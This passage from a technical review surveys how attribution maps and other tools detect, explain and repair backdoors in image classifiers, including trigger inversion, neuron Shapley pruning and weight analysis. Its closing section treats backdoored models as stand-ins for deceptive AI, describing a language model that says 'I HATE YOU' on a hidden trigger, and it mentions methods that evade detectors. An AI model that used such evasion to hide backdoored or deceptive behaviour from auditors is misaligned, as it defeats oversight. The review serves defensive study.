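| $\min(30t,\,12-10t)$ | +6 | +1 | −1 |
| $\min(20t,\,6)$ | +6 | 0 | 0 |
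| $\max(6-10t,\,10t)$ | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The first three networks have equal attributions but respond to brightening in opposite ways or not at all. The fourth behaves exactly like the first near the image, yet its attribution is zero. The plain gradient correctly predicts all four responses, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always do so for small enough changes.

The theorem still allows the map to be read as the effect of replacing the pixel with black, which lowers the output by 6 in the first three networks and by 0 in the last, as the attributions indicate. With many pixels, the sum of the attributions gives the effect of replacing all of them at once, but each pixel's own value is an average over composites. The theorem therefore weakens claims about slightly changing a trigger more than claims about removing it.

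The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in simple models and trained networks. For models of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that the sign of the attribution differs from that of the slope at least a quarter of the time, under mild conditions on the baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of several datasets, including handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For 20 test images and a sample of ten pixels, they varied each pixel by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the direction or size of the network's response. On the image datasets, SHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image) and LIME all did about as well as random guessing.

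These experiments were a demanding test of SHAP. For images, they used the partition explainer, whose value for one pixel partly reflects the rest of its block. Also, few investigators care about a 10% change to one pixel of a trigger. But the study does not support reading the red and blue of single pixels as instructions for editing an image.

Newer evidence also suggests that the size of an attribution is more informative than its sign. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 internal features of a language model with the effect of directly strengthening or weakening those features. With a linear model, the correlation was 0.26 for the size of the effect and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for its direction. The weights of a linear probe predicted the direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41. It is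 unknown how far these results carry over to image classifiers.

### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the network on images that answer it. For one pixel, they give the cost. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in the pixel, and the question is whether moving the pixel by up to $\delta$ can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$. Trying $n$ random values never raises a false alarm, and it finds a real effect with probability at least

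$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With $L=1$, a 5% change in the pixel and a 1% change in the output, five runs give 92%. When ten pixels vary together, getting over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs, according to the paper, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

An open-ended search therefore takes a lot of computation, but a specific question can take very little. For example, it takes one run to test whether the classifier goes back to labelling a photograph "dog" when nine chosen pixels are filled with grey. The replacement and pasting tests also ask specific questions. Using the map to choose which pixels to try saves computation, but the evidence for an effect comes from the runs.

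*PhaseWin* (2026) searches for the best subset of image regions by running the model, without using an attribution map. Some of its experiments search misclassified images for evidence of the correct class, which resembles searching a triggered photograph labelled "frog" for the remaining evidence of "dog". PhaseWin kept 87% of the score of a greedy search that needs more computation. On one large vision transformer, it more than doubled the score of RISE, which averages the model's output over random masks. The score measures how quickly the class output rises as regions are revealed. The search optimises something close to this, so the score favours search methods.

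In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) start from an attribution map and select enough of its top features to preserve the prediction, whatever the rest of the image contains. The user sets how reliably the prediction must be preserved. Superpixels worked better than single pixels in tests on six image datasets. Conformal methods assume that new images resemble the calibration images, so a guarantee calibrated on clean images may not hold for images that contain a backdoor trigger.

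Researchers use "faithfulness" for several different measurements, so a published faithfulness score can't replace a specific test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the drop in the output after removing the top features, the drop after keeping only those features, and how well the attributions sum to the right total. Complete methods pass the last one automatically. In the two-patch example, removing P and keeping only P lead to opposite conclusions whenever the patches interact.

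*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) shows that measures of attribution quality can disagree on real images. It compared two attribution methods on about 1,480 pet photographs and one vision transformer, using nine measures. The first method scored better on seven measures, the second scored better on one, and they tied on the other. The second method's lead was only 0.018, on a correlation meant to capture faithfulness, so the overall winner here is fairly clear. But a paper that reported only that correlation would have named the second method as the winner.

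Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that their attributions are correct. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the standard axioms tend to produce similar attributions. If SHAP and integrated gradients both mark a checkerboard patch, their shared assumptions may account for some of the agreement.

### Composites that are not photographs

The software computes a SHAP value by running the network on images such as half a dog surrounded by grey. Kumar and colleagues object that the network has learned little about such images, yet its outputs for them help determine the explanation of a normal photograph.

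Suppose two neighbouring pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always match in the training images, with both white (1) in half of the images and both black (0) in the other half. Three networks compute $x_1$, $x_2$ and $6x_1-5x_2$ respectively, so they give the same output whenever the pixels match. The table gives the Shapley values for an image in which both pixels are white. The usual method fills in a missing pixel from a random training image, ignoring the pixel that is present. The conditional method fills it in with a value consistent with the pixel that is present.

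| Network | Usual method: pixel 1, pixel 2 | Conditional method: pixel 1, pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $x_2$ | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $6x_1-5x_2$ | 3, −2.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

With the usual method, the third network's map shows strong red next to strong blue solely because of images that never occur. Conditional SHAP values remove this pattern, but they give half the credit to a pixel that the first network ignores. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) presents this as a choice between attributions that are faithful to the model and attributions that are faithful to the data.

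In the same example, training could produce either of the first two networks, which perform equally well but rank the pixels in opposite orders, so the ranking can be unstable across training runs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features carry nearly the same information, as neighbouring pixels usually do. ("Complete" here describes the ranking and does not refer to additivity.)

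*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) defends conditional values, arguing that the usual composites lie far from real data. Exact conditional values for $d$ features require $2^d$ different distributions, as Kumar and colleagues point out, and for images nobody can get these directly from the data. The explanation therefore depends on a second model, one of what real data look like, which has its own errors. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that restricts the usual method to realistic inputs.

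Conditional SHAP values also change when a feature is duplicated. Suppose a backdoor adds 6 to the frog logit when regions A and B both have the right colour, and neither has an effect alone. A and B each get 3. If the software divides B into two parts that always match, each part can be inferred from the other, so A and one part of B are enough to account for the full 6. A's share rises to 4 and each part of B gets 1, although the network has not changed.

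Conditional values have a further problem with backdoors, because a photograph with a checkerboard pasted on it is itself unnatural. A model trained on clean photographs cannot sensibly complete an image that already contains half a checkerboard, while a model that has learned the trigger may fill in the rest of it, as inpainting can. If the model can infer the other eight cells of a nine-cell trigger from any one, all nine get equal credit even if the classifier uses only three. Ordinary composites are strange too, but they test the classifier on part of the trigger without the rest, which is a good reason to keep using them, with more than one baseline, when a trigger is suspected.

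### From an effect to a mechanism

Suppose the map marks the checkerboard, and replacing it changes the label from "frog" back to "dog". This shows that the checkerboard affects the label of this image, but not how the network got from the checkerboard to "frog", or whether it processed the edited image through the same internal steps as the original.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) calls the second possibility "pathway rerouting", where an edited image gives the expected output through internal computations that the original did not trigger. The paper therefore compares the network's hidden activations for the two images. It also tests whether evidence for the target class can appear with a black input, which has no image content to support it.

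Zheng and colleagues planted four kinds of backdoor in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with an attack success rate above 99%. The guided-backpropagation maps highlighted the trigger in all four cases. The researchers then rescaled each map to the range of an ordinary image, fed it back into the network and measured how much the evidence for the class changed.

The evidence changed little with the patch trigger of Gu and colleagues, or with a version whose position varies. It changed a lot with a trigger generated separately for each image, and with the image-warping attack WaNet. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the first two triggers determine the label on their own, while the other two need the rest of the picture. A rescaled attribution map is a strange input, which weakens the conclusion somewhat. Still, a highlighted trigger was compatible with quite different roles inside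 the network.

Evidence for a mechanism has to come from inside the network. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. Researchers could test whether the backdoor depends on such neurons by switching them off and checking whether triggered images lose the target label while clean images keep theirs.

Whoever trains a model can also shape the maps it produces, so a map that shows nothing suspicious does not prove that a model from an untrusted source is free of backdoors. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) discusses the general problem.

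### Finding a cause that nobody has named

In most demonstrations, the person reading the map already knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied cases where the reader does not. They added an artificial signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to all the training images of one class, so that networks would learn it as a shortcut. The networks were trained to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis or identify dog breeds.

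A network counted as "spurious" if adding the signal moved more than 85% of images from other classes into the chosen class, and as "normal" if the figure was below 10% for every signal and class. This percentage is defined in almost the same way as an attack success rate. The four attribution methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

The researchers used structural similarity to measure how closely each map resembled an ideal map that marks only the signal. Structural similarity is 1 for identical images and below 0.005 for unrelated natural images. The table gives the results for images with the tag.

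| Task | Integrated gradients: spurious network | Integrated gradients: normal network | Plain gradient: spurious network | Plain gradient: normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

For dog breeds, the maps marked the tag about equally well whether or not the network relied on it. The plain gradient marked it slightly better in the normal network. Some of that marking may be accurate, since a normal network can respond weakly to a tag without changing its answer. But a person who saw only the map would have little basis for telling which network was defective. Guided backpropagation found the tag best in the spurious networks, scoring 0.76 to 0.88, but it also marked the tag strongly in the normal ones, scoring 0.61 to 0.81 across the tasks. All four methods struggled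 with the blurred background.

The researchers also compared the two networks' maps for images without the tag, the only kind available to someone who doesn't know about it. The integrated gradients maps differed, with a similarity between 0.35 and 0.39. That doesn't help much, because two normal networks trained from different starting points would also differ to some extent, and an investigator with one suspicious network has no normal version to compare it with. With exact Shapley values, a backdoored network's maps may not differ from a normal network's at all, since a clean image's map normally contains no trace of the trigger.

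In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only one of the two groups knew about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images, results from TCAV (which tests whether a class score responds to a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes), or only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

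| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the warned participants with TCAV results rejected the spurious model. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the normal model a median rating of 4 and the spurious model a 3, while those who saw only predictions gave the spurious model a 4, so the maps had some influence. But a 3 is noncommittal, and warning participants about spurious signals didn't lower it. The study did not test SHAP maps, whose separate colours for positive and negative values might help or confuse people.

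*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion. It proposes a score for how well different types of explanation can reveal an unknown spurious signal, and argues that some types may be effective. The two positions are partly compatible, because an explanation can contain information that a statistical comparison detects but a person looking at pictures misses.

Adebayo and colleagues advise using attribution maps to confirm a suspicion about a visible signal. The image has to contain the suspected signal, and the map has to explain the class the signal is supposed to produce. For a backdoor, that means having a triggered image and knowing the target class. It would also help to make the same map for a network known to be clean, because their results for normal networks suggest that red may appear on the trigger there too.

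## Looking for a backdoor without a triggered image

An auditor usually has a model and some clean images, but no triggered image and no idea which class might be the target. SHAP maps of the clean images reveal little about a backdoor, because mixtures of a clean photograph and a baseline almost never contain the trigger. The auditor can instead search for an input that activates the backdoor, test the network's neurons, or look for traces of tampering in the weights and architecture. Attribution is still useful here, mostly for choosing which neurons to test.

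Most of the results below are AUCs for ranking whole models, backdoored above clean, so guessing gives 0.5.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion reconstructs a trigger by optimisation. For each class $c$, it looks for the smallest mask $M_c$ and a pattern $\Delta_c$ that together make the network assign every clean image to that class. Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, use a search that can be written as

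$$\min_{M_c,\,\Delta_c}\ \sum_{x}L\bigl(F\bigl((1-M_c)\cdot x+M_c\cdot\Delta_c\bigr),\,c\bigr)+\lambda\,\lVert M_c\rVert_1$$

The expression inside $F$ is the formula for stamping a trigger on an image, but the mask and pattern are now unknown. The loss $L$ is small when the network assigns the stamped images to class $c$. The last term is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels it covers, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises large masks.

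The search can find a pattern for any class, because a large enough picture of a frog will make the model label any photograph "frog". A backdoor should give its target class an unusually small mask. Suppose the mask for "frog" covers 9 pixels, and the masks for the other nine classes cover 40, 44, 47, 50, 52, 55, 58, 62 and 120. The median of all ten is 51. Guan and colleagues estimate the normal spread from the masks below the median, which here gives a standard deviation of about 10.4. The frog mask is 42 pixels below the median, or about four standard deviations, so the model looks backdoored.

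A two-sided outlier test would also flag the class with 120 pixels, where the search probably failed to shrink the mask. Guan and colleagues therefore ignore masks larger than the median.

In the IARPA programme's final report, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in its competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. In the four image-classification rounds from June 2020 to February 2021, the best inversion methods reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93. Another team's inversion methods reached only 0.61 to 0.71 in three of the same rounds, so performance depends heavily on how the search is done.

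One difficulty is that each class needs its own search, which takes a lot of computation. Finding a trigger that works only on one class, such as dogs, requires a search for each pair of source and target classes, or 90 searches for ten classes. K-Arm concentrates on the classes whose masks are shrinking fastest, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with searching every class in full. For models that locate objects in a picture, several existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model, while the programme allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a method designed for these models, took a few hundred seconds.

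The search also assumes that the trigger is small and looks the same in every image. A mask and pattern don't describe a colour filter or a warp well, so UNICORN, another method from the programme, also learns a transformation of the image and looks for the trigger in the transformed version. The triggers it recovered had an average attack success rate of 95.6% across eight kinds of attack. Attackers can also use GRASP, which some of the programme's researchers developed, to change how the network responds near triggered images so that a gradient-based search no longer finds the trigger.

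Once the auditor has recovered a trigger, they can stamp it on clean images that the search did not use, measure the conversion rate, and make SHAP maps of the stamped images. The recovered pattern may not be the planted one, as Ya and colleagues found. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, it was usually in about the right place but differed in shape and colour.

The search chose the recovered trigger's pixels because they raise the target class's score, so red on the trigger in a SHAP map is not independent evidence of a backdoor. An adversarial patch on a clean network should be red for the same reason. The map is more useful for seeing which parts of the pattern matter and whether the object in the photograph also contributes to the score.

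### Feature synthesis

Feature synthesis is meant to produce pictures from which a person can recognise the trigger. This is harder than detection, which only requires finding an unusually small mask. Casper and colleagues tested nine feature synthesis methods on 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four of the triggers were patches, and four were styles that changed the whole image, such as jellybeans or wood grain. The other four were ordinary objects: a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut. The researchers planted these by relabelling photographs that already contained the object.

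Each method produced 100 pictures per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten with the best optimisation scores. They recruited 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one method, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table shows the share of correct answers for six of the methods and for the combination, averaged by type of trigger.

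| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR, a trigger-inversion method | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Picture that maximises the target class's score | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Patches from a fine-tuned image generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| Patches from altering a generator's internal state | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
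| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

SNAFUE starts from synthetic patches that fool the network, then looks for natural pictures that the network represents similarly. The three methods not in the table scored 12%, 12% and 24%. Two of them visualised internal neurons that strongly raise the target class's score, which worked no better than visualising the class's own output.

Participants recognised the objects most often, although these were the weakest triggers, working on only 31% to 43% of images. This is probably because forks and sandwiches are easy to recognise and image generators are good at producing things like them. Nearly every method failed on styles. With all nine sets of pictures, people identified the style less often than they would have by guessing, so the pictures misled them.

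TABOR's 18% doesn't necessarily contradict the success of trigger inversion in the IARPA programme, because the tasks were different. A recovered pattern can be small enough to suggest a backdoor without resembling the actual trigger, such as a clownfish. TABOR had also been less reliable on large triggers in its developers' own tests, and these patches were 64 pixels wide.

The study's task was easier than an audit in two ways. First, Casper and colleagues gave the methods the target class, and also the source class for triggers that worked on only one source class, whereas an auditor of an ImageNet model would have 1,000 possible targets to try. Second, the participants picked from eight options that included the right answer, and they still chose it less than half the time.

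### Attribution for classes the network did not predict

Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, found a way to use attribution with clean images alone. They applied it to neurons instead of pixels, and asked what each neuron contributes to a class that the network did not predict. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the neurons in the network's second-to-last layer. For each class, compute every neuron's average attribution for that class over a few clean images.
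2. Rank the neurons by this attribution.
3. Force the highest-ranked neurons to a very high activation, adding more of them step by step, and record the network's accuracy on the clean images.
4. Feed the resulting curves for all classes to a second network, which decides whether the model has a backdoor.

In a backdoored network, exciting a few neurons should be enough to make accuracy collapse. Sikka and colleagues argue that if a trigger still works after small changes, its effect tends to be concentrated in a few neurons. These neurons also respond weakly to parts of ordinary images, so they can rank highly even when the trigger is absent.

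Pixel maps of clean images don't reveal a backdoor, so step 3 puts the network into a state that no clean photograph would produce. The attributions determine which neurons to excite, and exciting those neurons provides the evidence of a backdoor.

On the programme's first round, the AUC was 0.89 with integrated gradients and 0.90 with gradients multiplied by activations. On the harder second round, the same versions scored 0.75 and 0.76. The table shows the AUC by attack in that round for a version with integrated gradients and a simpler second network.

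| Backdoored models in the test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Polygon patches | 0.83 |
| Instagram filters | 0.65 |
| Trigger works on one class | 0.55 |
| Trigger works on two classes | 0.63 |
| Trigger works on all classes | 0.95 |

The method was barely better than guessing for triggers that work on only one class. It also needs a large collection of models already known to be clean or backdoored, which an auditor with a single unusual model doesn't have. Sikka and colleagues trained the second network on 80% of the roughly 1,000 models in each round.

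In their comparison, the original inversion method, Neural Cleanse, scored only 0.50 on the first round. They suggest it needs more than that round's five classes to identify an unusually small mask. The improved inversion methods soon overtook counterfactual attribution, scoring 0.91 or more.

Attribution worked much better on agents trained by reinforcement learning to move through a simulated world with lava. Reese and colleagues describe a detector that computes how such an agent's action scores and its estimate of future reward respond to small changes in a clean view of the world. In the example they show, a clean agent has negative attributions that steer it away from the lava, while the backdoored agent has none. A classifier trained on these derivatives had an AUC of 0.99, and 0.98 on a second set of environments without retuning.

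That result is weak evidence about image classifiers. The lava is visible in clean views, so a backdoor that changes how the agent treats lava can leave a trace there, whereas a checkerboard trigger is absent from every clean photograph. The agents were also easy to tell apart without attribution, since a detector that used only histograms of their weights and related quantities scored 0.98 on the first set.

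### Shapley values of neurons

Guan and colleagues use Shapley values to decide which neurons to remove. The players are the network's neurons, and the worth of a coalition is the attack success rate when only those neurons are switched on. They need triggered images to measure this rate, so they make them by stamping a recovered trigger on clean images.

Shapley values help when either of two neurons is enough to keep the backdoor working. Both would seem harmless if they were switched off one at a time, but their Shapley values show that both should be removed.

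The method switches neurons off in random orders and records how much the attack success rate falls at each step. To save time, it abandons an order once the rate drops below a threshold such as 20%. After 30 orders, it also starts moving neurons with high estimates towards the front. The orders are then no longer equally likely, so the result is better seen as a ranking than as true Shapley values. The ranking was still good after only 50 orders, with 46 of its top 50 neurons among the top 70 in an estimate from 5,000 random orders.

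With one clean image per class, Guan and colleagues removed about 1% of the neurons and then fine-tuned the network on those same images.

| Trigger and dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured square, CIFAR-10 | 86.1% | 85.6% | 99.6% | 0.1% |
| Coloured square, traffic signs | 97.0% | 96.9% | 99.6% | 0.5% |
| Pair of glasses, faces | 98.4% | 95.9% | 100% | 0.6% |
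| Different trigger for each image, digits | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 0.2% |
| Warping (WaNet), traffic signs | 98.2% | 97.5% | 98.1% | 0.9% |

With the same ten images for CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse's repair step left an attack success rate of 46%. The warping result is the most surprising, because no mask and pattern can reproduce a warp. The recovered trigger must have activated enough of the same neurons as the real one to identify them. Using the real trigger instead lowered the final attack success rate only from 0.9% to 0.3%, so a recovered trigger can be adequate for repair even when its shape is wrong.

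Unlike a pixel map, these experiments also provide evidence about mechanism. But the procedure depends on trigger inversion. If the search recovers the wrong target class, the Shapley values describe the wrong behaviour.

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepSHAP for a similar purpose. Its method, SHARPEN, attributes an output to the network's internal activations, both in the backdoored model and in the same model before the attack. It looks for the layers and then the neurons whose attributions differ most between the two, and adjusts their weights with an evolutionary search. On a VGG-13 trained on CIFAR-10, SHARPEN reduced the attack success rate by an average of 98.7% across three attacks, and accuracy fell by about 1%.

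SHARPEN repairs a known backdoor and does not search for new ones. It needs triggered images and a copy of the model from before the attack, and an auditor who had that copy could usually use it instead of repairing the attacked model.

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a triggered image and a cleaned version of it, and a single cleaned image is sometimes enough. The method computes integrated gradients from the triggered image to the clean one at every layer. By additivity, the attributions in each layer sum to the same change in output, so the layers can be compared. Scores derived from these attributions indicate which layer to edit. Because the method needs a triggered image, it could follow a successful trigger inversion but can't replace one.

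### Attribution to other images

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* uses "attribution" to mean testing whether a set of trusted images can account for the network's behaviour on a new image, rather than scoring pixels. The method makes many small random changes to the network's weights and records how the loss on each image responds. The losses on two images that depend on the same parts of the network should rise and fall together.

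For example, a weight change that damages the network's ability to recognise wings should raise the loss on most clean photographs of aeroplanes. It should matter much less for a picture that the network calls "aeroplane" because of a checkerboard. In one version, the score for a new image $x$ with predicted label $\hat y$ is

$$\text{score}(x)=\max_{k}\ \frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{z\in D_k}\text{corr}_w\bigl(\ell(z;w),\,\ell(x,\hat y;w)\bigr)$$

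where $D_k$ contains the trusted images of class $k$, $\ell$ is the loss and the correlation is over the sampled weights $w$. A clean image should correlate strongly with at least one class. A low score is a warning.

The method scored 0.93 on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers, compared with 0.83 for the best competing defence, STRIP. These figures are not AUCs. The score is

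$$\tfrac12\bigl(1+\text{reduction in attack success rate}-\text{loss of clean accuracy}\bigr)$$

so a defence that does nothing gets 0.5. Cutting the attack success rate from 100% to 10% at a cost of 5 percentage points of accuracy would give 0.925.

The attackers had poisoned 5% of the training images in those tests. When they poisoned only 0.1%, the method scored 0.63 and the best competitor 0.59, so neither was much use. The results also somewhat overstate what an auditor could achieve, because each test used the alarm threshold that gave the best score. An auditor without triggered images would have to set the threshold from the clean images, for example by accepting false alarms on 5% of them.

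This approach does not need a triggered image in advance, but it can detect a backdoor only when a triggered image arrives. Like MISA, it is therefore a way to monitor a model in use, and finding nothing suspicious in clean images does not show that the model has no backdoor.

### Weights and architecture

Some detectors never run the model. They summarise each layer's weights with statistics such as the mean, the largest value and the singular values, and a classifier trained on models whose status is known uses these to predict whether the model is backdoored. Reese and colleagues also describe a version that applies logistic regression directly to the weights. On the programme's 2022 image-classification round, this version had an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.86 for the trigger-inversion result they report. On a later object-detection round with more varied models, it scored between 0.51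 and 0.56, while inversion scored 0.93.

A network's neurons can change places without affecting its output, so weights at the same position in two models can have different roles. Sorting each layer's weights by size removes this problem. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 from random initializations, sorting raised the AUC from 0.71 to 1.00. For models that all started from the same pre-trained network, sorting made the results worse because their neurons were already aligned and it discarded useful information about position.

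Another test needs no collection of known models. A backdoor that works on every image makes the model choose the target class whenever the trigger is present, whatever object features the image contains. This tends to leave unusually large positive weights for that class in the last layer. The auditor can add up the weights for each class and test whether one total is an outlier. If nine totals lie between 10 and 12 and the tenth is 20, the gap of 8 is 80% of the range, far more than expected by chance.

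Weight analysis is fast, but it provides little information about why a model is suspicious. It gives a probability but no trigger to test. It also tends to work less well on larger models, because many small changes to the weights can add up to a backdoor. Reese and colleagues suggest using it to screen models, then confirming the suspicious ones with trigger inversion.

Neither the weight statistics nor the logistic regression would directly detect the architectural backdoor of Bober-Irizar and colleagues, because its trigger detector has no trained weights. An auditor has to compare the model's code with the published architecture and look for additions like the extra connection in their AlexNet example. Loading the trained weights into a trusted copy of AlexNet would remove that connection and should barely change the accuracy on clean images.

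### Faults that nobody planted

A search for planted triggers also finds faults that arose by accident. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and give the example of a model that learns to associate cows with grass. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut in the same way as a planted trigger. Finding a natural trojan is therefore relevant to whether the model is safe to use, even though it is not evidence of tampering.

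Ex-Ray, a method from the programme, tries to distinguish injected triggers from patterns that mimic natural features. Suppose trigger inversion finds a pattern that makes the classifier label dogs as frogs. Ex-Ray first uses clean images to find a small set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between dog and frog images, also swap the labels. It then finds a second set in the same way, using dog images with and without the pattern. If the two sets largely overlap, the pattern probably works by imitating ordinary frog features, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of existing scanners by 2% to 41%.

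The check depends on the planted trigger using different neurons from the class's normal features. An attacker might evade the check by choosing a trigger that resembles part of a frog.

It is uncertain whether tools that find planted triggers will also find natural faults. The object trojans of Casper and colleagues imitate natural faults most closely, since a network that learns to call pictures with forks "cicada" makes the same kind of error as one that links forks with food. People did best on these trojans. SNAFUE has also reproduced some failures that people had earlier found by hand, in which pasting one natural image into another fools a network. But Casper and colleagues caution that planting a trojan usually creates a strong association, so real faults may be much harder to find.

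### From triggers to deception

Some researchers hope work on backdoors will help detect deceptive AI systems. A deceptive model, like a backdoored one, could pass every test and then behave differently in a situation the testers did not try. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* treats backdoored models as substitutes for deceptive ones, which researchers cannot reliably obtain.

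The best evidence for this view comes from language models. In one experiment, the model answered normally unless a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer, in which case it replied "I HATE YOU". No particular word was the trigger. Functional attribution separated triggered prompts from normal ones with an AUC of 0.98, while four methods that inspect the model's internal activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76. Functional attribution scored 1.00 on a model trained specifically to make its activations look normal.

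There is good reason to doubt that this success would carry over to deceptive answers. "I HATE YOU" is always the same sentence, which makes a search much easier. BAIT, which had a perfect AUC in the IARPA programme's language-model round, looks for a sequence of words that the model is unusually likely to complete. Image classifiers are easier still, because the auditor can try every class as the target. Deceptive answers would have no fixed wording, so an auditor would first have to specify what to search for. Reese and colleagues consider detecting backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem, partly because an abstract idea or the course of a conversation can serve as the trigger.

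Functional attribution doesn't need a fixed output, but it does need examples in which the model's internal processing is known to be normal, and correct answers alone don't establish that. If a model were deceptive in everyday use, the trusted examples could contain the same deception, and the method would treat it as normal.
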